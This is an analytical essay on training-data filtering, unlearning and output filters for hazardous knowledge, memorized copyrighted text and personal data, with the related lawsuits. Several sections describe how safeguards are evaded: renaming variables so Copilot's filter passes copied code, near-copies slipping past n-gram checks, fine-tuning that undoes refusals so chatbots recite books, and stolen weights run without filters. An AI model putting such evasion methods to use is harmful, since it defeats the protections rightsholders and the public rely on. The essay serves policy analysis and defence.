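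The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that models increasingly gain hacking ability as a by-product of getting better at programming and working independently. Attacking software and fixing bugs both involve finding places where the code does something its author didn't intend. A filter that removed everything useful for attacking software would also remove much of what makes a model good at writing it.

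A model can test its guesses about software immediately by running the code, but testing a guess about a virus takes a laboratory, materials and weeks of work. A missing fact is therefore a bigger obstacle in biology than in software, though the obstacle may shrink if models direct more of the laboratory work themselves.

AISI did not compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so the test is indirect evidence about filtering. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Because of these conditions, the results may not predict attacks on real companies well. The conditions explain much less about why both Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, and the most likely reason is general improvement. Filtering could still remove some knowledge of particular attacks and slow a model down, but that seems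 to help little against models that build their own tools.

This also changes how to read the cybersecurity scores in the WMDP table, where unlearning brought Zephyr down to the level of guessing on questions about attack tools and techniques. Zephyr was too weak to attack a hardened network before or after unlearning. A stronger model with a low score on such questions might still be able to find a new flaw in a program.

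Li and colleagues make a similar distinction within biology between two ways AI could raise the danger. It could make existing threats available to more people, and it could open up new areas of biology. Filtering suits the first because the knowledge is already in specific documents. It is much less clear that filtering would stop a model from discovering something that no document contains.

### Filtering as a case for open release

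Supporters of open-weight models see filtering training data as a way to release them more safely. EleutherAI's blog post on *Deep Ignorance* argues that training a model to refuse, or checking what users type, can work at best when people use the model only through an interface that its developer monitors. People can run a downloaded model without that interface, so filtering is one of the few protections that remain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also considers filtering promising for open-weight models, but warns of high costs and filtering errors. It adds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviors.

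O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data works for facts but not for tendencies. This may explain why researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to trick into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude or compliant without any precise knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove. If so, a developer can use filtering to keep knowledge out of a model, but not to make it well behaved.

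The case for open release is reasonable for specialized biology, if "safer" means that restoring the knowledge takes real effort. It would be stronger if developers published more about their filtering. Several large companies say they filter their training data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. Anthropic's experiment, published the same month, gave more detail than most. A regulator who wanted to require filtering before release would need that information, plus a fine-tuning test by someone outside the company.

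Filtering does little to justify openly releasing a model that can hack as well as Astra. An open model with that ability may not be far off. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in its cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

### Limits on release

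Companies that keep the weights can restrict who uses the model instead. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI delayed Astra's release after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Under OpenAI's definition, a "Critical" model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Days later, the company gave vetted security professionals a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions. Many of them had complained that leading models refused too many of their requests.

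Li and colleagues proposed something similar in 2024. Ordinary users would get an unlearned model, while approved virologists and security staff would get the original. They supported this because unlearning cybersecurity knowledge could harm defenders as much as attackers. For biology, a company could instead train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing papers. *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtered models use such information well when they receive it, which is a worry with open-weight models but would be useful here.

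All these arrangements require a company to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. A student, or a laboratory in a country where the company doesn't do business, may find it harder to get approval than a large American university. Open-weight models avoid this problem, which is one reason scientists value them.

### The objection from science

Critics object that filtering removes knowledge that vaccine researchers, doctors and safety officers need. The experiments give them some support. Li and colleagues left purely defensive topics such as biosafety out of WMDP, but their unlearning still damaged Zephyr's knowledge of basic virology. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss. When Anthropic's researchers made their filter stricter, the model got worse at ordinary biology and chemistry first. Glarou and Jaggi targeted medical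 knowledge only to test their method, but few people would want a public model to lack it.

Filtering also has a better record than the objection implies, since general scores barely changed in *Deep Ignorance*. But those scores come from school and university exam questions, which can't measure the loss of the specialist literature that virologists depend on and the filter is designed to remove. In a fair test, working virologists would use a filtered and an unfiltered model for the same tasks without knowing which was which.

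Researchers who need the missing material can put it in the prompt or fine-tune an open-weight model on their own papers, a modest inconvenience for a well-funded laboratory. An attacker with those papers would do the same, so the more easily scientists can restore the knowledge, the less the filter protects everyone else.

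## Does it matter what a model stores if a filter blocks the output?

An output filter checks a model's text before the user sees it. Unlike filtering the training data, it doesn't affect what the model stores in its weights. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all pointed to such filters when courts or lawmakers asked about copied text. Even if a filter stops users from seeing a memorized lyric, it matters whether the weights contain it, mainly because other people can get hold of the weights, or of a version of the model that the developer's safeguards no longer cover.

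### The model and the system

A model is a file of weights. A system is everything a user deals with, including the software that samples tokens, the developer's standing instructions, the checks on prompts and answers, and any staff who watch for misuse. One model can run in several systems at once. For example, a company's chatbot may have a strict filter while business customers reach the same model through a programming interface with a looser one. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has only the filters they install themselves.

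Cooper and Grimmelmann list several ways for a developer to keep memorized text from reaching users. The developer can retrain the model so that it memorizes less, which changes what the weights hold. It can also refuse certain prompts or compare each answer with a database of copyrighted works, but these methods leave the weights unchanged.

The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the *New York Times* lawsuit by joking that the newspaper should sue a toothpick company, since anyone who measures a toothpick precisely enough and converts its length into letters can find the day's lead article. He has a point that an elaborate enough prompt can itself supply the text it is meant to extract. But the comparison fits the *Times* examples badly, because a toothpick yields every text equally well and whoever measures it must already know the article, whereas GPT-4 continued real articles from their openings.

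Policy debates often confuse a model with the system built around it. When a House of Lords committee asked about models, Google's Roxanne Carter credited output filters with managing memorization, but those filters are part of the system.

### How a filter finds copied text

A simple filter breaks each protected text into overlapping runs of n words and stores them in an index. It then checks every run of n words in the model's answer against the index. An answer of L words contains L − n + 1 such runs.

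Suppose the index uses five-word runs and holds one sentence by Dickens, "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times". The software ignores capitals and punctuation. It would find these matches in four possible answers:

| Answer | Runs in the answer | Runs found in the index |
|---|---|---|
| It was the best of times, it was the worst of times | 8 | 8 |
| It was the best of times, and it was the worst of times | 9 | 4 |
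| It was the finest of times, and it was the foulest of times | 9 | 0 |
| C'était le meilleur des temps, c'était le pire des temps | 6 | 0 |

A filter that blocked every five-word match with the training data would block many ordinary phrases, so real filters need to match longer runs. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter for suggestions that overlapped with training code by about 150 characters. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) tested that filter and introduced another, MemFree, which checks ten-token runs. MemFree's index of an 800-gigabyte training collection took up 40.5 gigabytes, or 1.6 gigabytes when limited to runs that appeared more than once, which models are most likely to memorize.

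The MemFree index contains no readable text. The software puts each run through several fixed formulas. Each formula gives a position in a long row of bits, and the software sets the bit there to 1. To check a new run, it calculates that run's positions. If any of those bits is still 0, the run is definitely not in the index. If all of them are 1, the run is probably there, but other runs may have set the same bits by chance. The probability of such a false alarm is about:

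(1 − e^(−kr/m))ᵏ

Here k is the number of formulas, r the number of runs in the index and m the number of bits. With 10 bits per run and 7 formulas, the probability of a false alarm is about 0.8%. With 30 bits per run and 21 formulas, it is about one in 1.8 million, so a developer can make false alarms very rare by using more storage.

As the model writes, MemFree blocks any token that would complete a sequence in the index, and the model picks another. Copilot's filter instead checked finished suggestions and discarded any that matched.

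### What gets past a filter

Changing one word breaks every exact match that would include it, so a filter that checks for ten-word matches will miss a copy in which every tenth word has been changed. A filter that checks for 150-character matches, or roughly 25 words, could miss a copy with only 4% of its words changed, which most readers would still call a copy.

Near-copies can get past a filter even when users don't ask for them. When Ippolito and colleagues stopped models from writing exact copies, the models often produced near-copies with spelling errors, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and". The filter blocks a token but leaves the memorized passage in the weights, so the model can resume it a word later. In the worst case, including near-copies roughly doubled the number of passages counted as memorized.

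Copilot's filter stopped it from completing a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. But when researchers gave the variables in the prompt French names, Copilot wrote the same function with French names and the filter let it through. A filter that checks output against an index of English text likewise misses translations, although publishing a translation of a novel normally requires the author's permission.

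Filters also block lawful text. A critic may want to quote a paragraph in a review, and a songwriter may want to check her own lyrics, but comparing words can't distinguish these uses from piracy. A looser test that also caught paraphrases would block more lawful text, and Ippolito and colleagues warn that their own measure of close copying could produce many false alarms.

### The EU's Code of Practice

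The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to have a copyright policy. The copyright chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a voluntary way to show that they have one. Companies that sign it promise "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training content. They also promise that their terms will prohibit infringing uses, though for open-source models a notice in the documentation is enough.

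Earlier drafts also included measures aimed at the model itself. The second draft prescribed measures against overfitting, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) called their removal a relief. The third draft, which the law firm Slaughter and May quotes, asked for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that a model memorizes protected content "to the extent that it repeatedly produces copyright-infringing outputs". Communia (2025), the copyright reform group, points out that the final version has no measure aimed at memorization in the model.

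The Code's final wording is still ambiguous. It refers to preventing "models from generating outputs", which a filter doesn't strictly do, since it only withholds text the model has generated. But the stated aim is to reduce the risk from "a downstream AI system", so a filter on a company's own chatbot probably satisfies the Code.

A filter is a much weaker answer for open-weight models. The special rule for open-source releases covers only the terms of use, so developers of these models must still have technical safeguards. But the only safeguards sure to remain after a download are those built into the weights, for example through deduplication or the goldfish loss. A developer could argue that little beyond these is "proportionate" for a free model.

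IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the AI Act's rules for these models became enforceable in August 2026 for new models and will a year later for existing ones. The newsletter item *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories to the Code before enforcement began, not including Meta, whose open-weight Llama models have reproduced whole books. Signing doesn't protect a company from copyright claims, because under the Code's express terms, following it doesn't amount to complying with copyright law. A signatory with an excellent filter could still lose a case like the one in Munich, where the order covered the model as well as its answers.

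### The agreement over Claude's lyrics

The music publishers who sued Anthropic in October 2023 also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. They wanted Anthropic to keep its "guardrails" against infringing outputs and to stop using their lyrics to train new models. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation* (2025), which Judge Lee signed on 2 January 2025, settled only the request about guardrails.

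Under the agreement, Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails and apply consistent ones to new models and products. It may change them as long as this doesn't "materially diminish the efficacy of the Guardrails". If the publishers report that lyrics are getting past the guardrails, Anthropic must investigate and say in writing when and how it will fix the problem, or that it won't. The publishers can then go back to the judge.

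The stipulation provides that nothing in it is an admission of liability, and it does not affect the dispute over training. Music Business Worldwide reported that Universal described the agreement as "effectively acknowledging the merits" of the claims about Claude's outputs, which overstates it.

The agreement doesn't say how to measure how well a guardrail works, and the two sides later argued about this. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement* (2025) describes two sets of evidence from the same six months. One is a random sample of 5 million prompts and answers, and the other is about 15,000 that Anthropic found by searching for titles and lyrics of the songs in the case. The publishers also planned to rely on lyrics that their investigators had obtained from Claude on dates when the guardrails were presumably in place.

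The court ordered the publishers to disclose how many of their own prompts were in the random sample, how many of those produced lyrics and how many didn't. If the publishers wanted to show that the guardrails had failed, it was only fair to let Anthropic show how often the guardrails had worked. The publishers refused to give the same figures for the 15,000 conversations because a keyword search doesn't produce a representative sample.

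Both sets of evidence are useful, but they measure different things. Suppose 1,000 of the 5 million conversations contain a request for lyrics, and the filter misses 50 of them. The filter has failed in one conversation in 100,000, but in 5% of the cases where it was needed. A developer would probably quote the first figure and a songwriter the second. The investigators' successes can't support either figure unless we know how many attempts they made.

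The publishers say that Anthropic added the guardrails only after the lawsuit, according to PayAuthors, while Anthropic says it had long used them and later strengthened them. If the publishers are right, the guardrails don't excuse what Claude output earlier. In their *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers also complain about "new" lyrics that Claude writes based on theirs. A filter that looks for copied words would let most of those through.

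Building a filter can create a legal risk. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* reports an October 2025 ruling that let claims over users' infringement continue. The publishers argued that Anthropic had collected prompts and outputs while developing its guardrails, and so knew what users were doing. Anthropic had objected that guardrails "aren't proof of infringement", as Complete Music Update's *Guardrails aren't proof of infringement says Anthropic* (2025) puts it. The objection has some merit as policy, since a company that never looked would have been harder to accuse of knowing. But the ruling decided only whether the claims could go ahead, and the publishers dropped them in 2026, according to PayAuthors, which cites Anthropic's filing.

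### Blocking a person's name

Some filters block a person's name instead of copied text. OpenAI offered to do this for the public figure in noyb's first complaint. The method takes little work and doesn't change the weights, but names don't identify people reliably. A filter for "Marta Lind", the invented vet who wanted to be removed from a model, would block answers about every other Marta Lind. It would miss any question that gave her address and asked who lived there.

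The French regulator, CNIL, recognizes the problem of shared names. Its *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects' rights* advises developers to tell people what extra information, such as an image or a username, will help to identify them. This information helps staff who search a dataset but is little use to a filter that compares strings of letters.

The CNIL generally expects developers to handle requests to be forgotten by retraining, perhaps periodically so that one new model covers many requests. PPC Land reports that it accepts robust output filters when retraining would be disproportionate, and that it prefers general rules against generating personal data to blacklists of names. A general rule might stop a chatbot from giving any private person's home address. It would protect people who never made a request, and it would avoid creating a list of everyone who did, which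 users could uncover by trying names.

General rules can also block useful answers, such as a plumber's phone number. But a rule against unsupported accusations of crime might have stopped ChatGPT's invented story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, because a filter can check an answer even if no training document contains it.

### What filters do well

Most of the harm in these disputes comes from what models output. People can't read a novel by looking at a model's weights, and a stored phone number doesn't bother anyone if no user ever sees it. The US Copyright Office also gave effective guardrails some weight in favour of fair use.

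Developers can also improve a filter after release, sometimes within a day, because adding a song to an index takes far less work than retraining a model. Ippolito and colleagues found that MemFree didn't harm their models' performance, whereas differential privacy removed much of VaultGemma's factual knowledge. A filter can also catch text that a model copies from a web page it has just retrieved, which is the kind of copying at issue in Like Company's case against Google.

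### Weights without the filter

All of these advantages depend on the developer controlling access to the weights. An employee can copy them or an outsider can steal them, and the copy won't include the filter. A developer that publishes an open-weight model gives everyone the weights.

Users can undo some safeguards with only the access that a company's own service provides. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned chatbots that had refused to recite books. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o produced no run of more than 26 words from any of the 81 books. After fine-tuning on other authors' fiction, the chatbots recited books, with single copied runs of more than 460 words. Training on out-of-copyright novels gave similar results, but training on machine-written stories had little effect. This suggests that fine-tuning led the models to reproduce text they had already memorized.

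Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B from both before and after it was trained to follow instructions, which allowed a more direct check. The earlier version recited books readily and the later one hardly did. Fine-tuning the later version restored most of the recitation, so Meta's training had suppressed it without removing the text from the model.

These experiments mostly defeated refusals, which a developer trains into the weights. A filter outside the weights is harder to remove by fine-tuning. Gemini's filter often left the answer empty, with a notice giving the book's title and the position of the matching passage. Gemini returned such notices for *Sapiens*, by Yuval Noah Harari, but still reproduced about 42% of the book in runs of more than 50 words.

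Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books in its filtering software as well as in the weights. The notices show that the software can identify the books, but it could do that without storing readable text, by using an index of coded runs of text labeled with their titles and positions. Google would still have needed a copy of the books to build such an index.

In the Google Books case, the plaintiffs feared that hackers would steal the scanned books and release them. The court found Google's security "impressive" and the fear "hypothetical", but accepted that poor security could outweigh an otherwise transformative use. A developer could make the same defence for weights that contain memorized novels if it could show comparable security. Liu and colleagues add that the standard may keep changing, because protection that satisfied a court one year can fail against the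 next year's attacks.

### Judging the model or judging the system

The choice between the two determines what evidence a developer has to produce.

| | If the rule applies to the model | If the rule applies to the system |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer tests | The weights, with all filters off | The product as users meet it |
| Evidence about copying | How easily particular works come out, compared with similar works from after training, and again after some fine-tuning | A random sample of real conversations, plus the failure rate when users ask for protected text |
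| Evidence about care | Records of deduplication and other training choices | Updates to the index, answers to complaints, lawful text blocked by mistake |
| When to repeat the tests | For new weights, and when better extraction methods appear | Whenever the model, the filter or its settings change |
| What the tests miss | Copying from web pages or prompts | What someone who has the weights could extract |

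Model tests take a lot of effort because somebody has to choose the works, and nobody can test every book. But a rightsholder can run many of them on an open-weight model without the developer's help. Only the developer has the conversation logs that a system test needs, and handing over 5 million real conversations raises privacy problems. Tests with invented requests avoid those problems, but they depend on guessing how people will phrase their questions.

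A rule that applies to the whole system, including the filter, suits a developer that keeps its weights secure and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model. Such a rule addresses what the public can obtain, although it doesn't settle whether the weights are legally a copy. The rule should also require evidence of security, since a thief could run the model without the filter. For an open-weight model, only tests of the model itself are informative, because each user chooses the rest of the system, including any filter.

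Many companies fall between these cases. Some sell fine-tuning, and some supply their weights to businesses that run the model on their own machines. The EU's Code applies when a company provides its model to another business under a contract, so the developer can't rely only on the filter on its own chatbot. It could require the customer to install an equivalent filter, but unless it tests the model without one, it won't know what users could extract when that filter fails.
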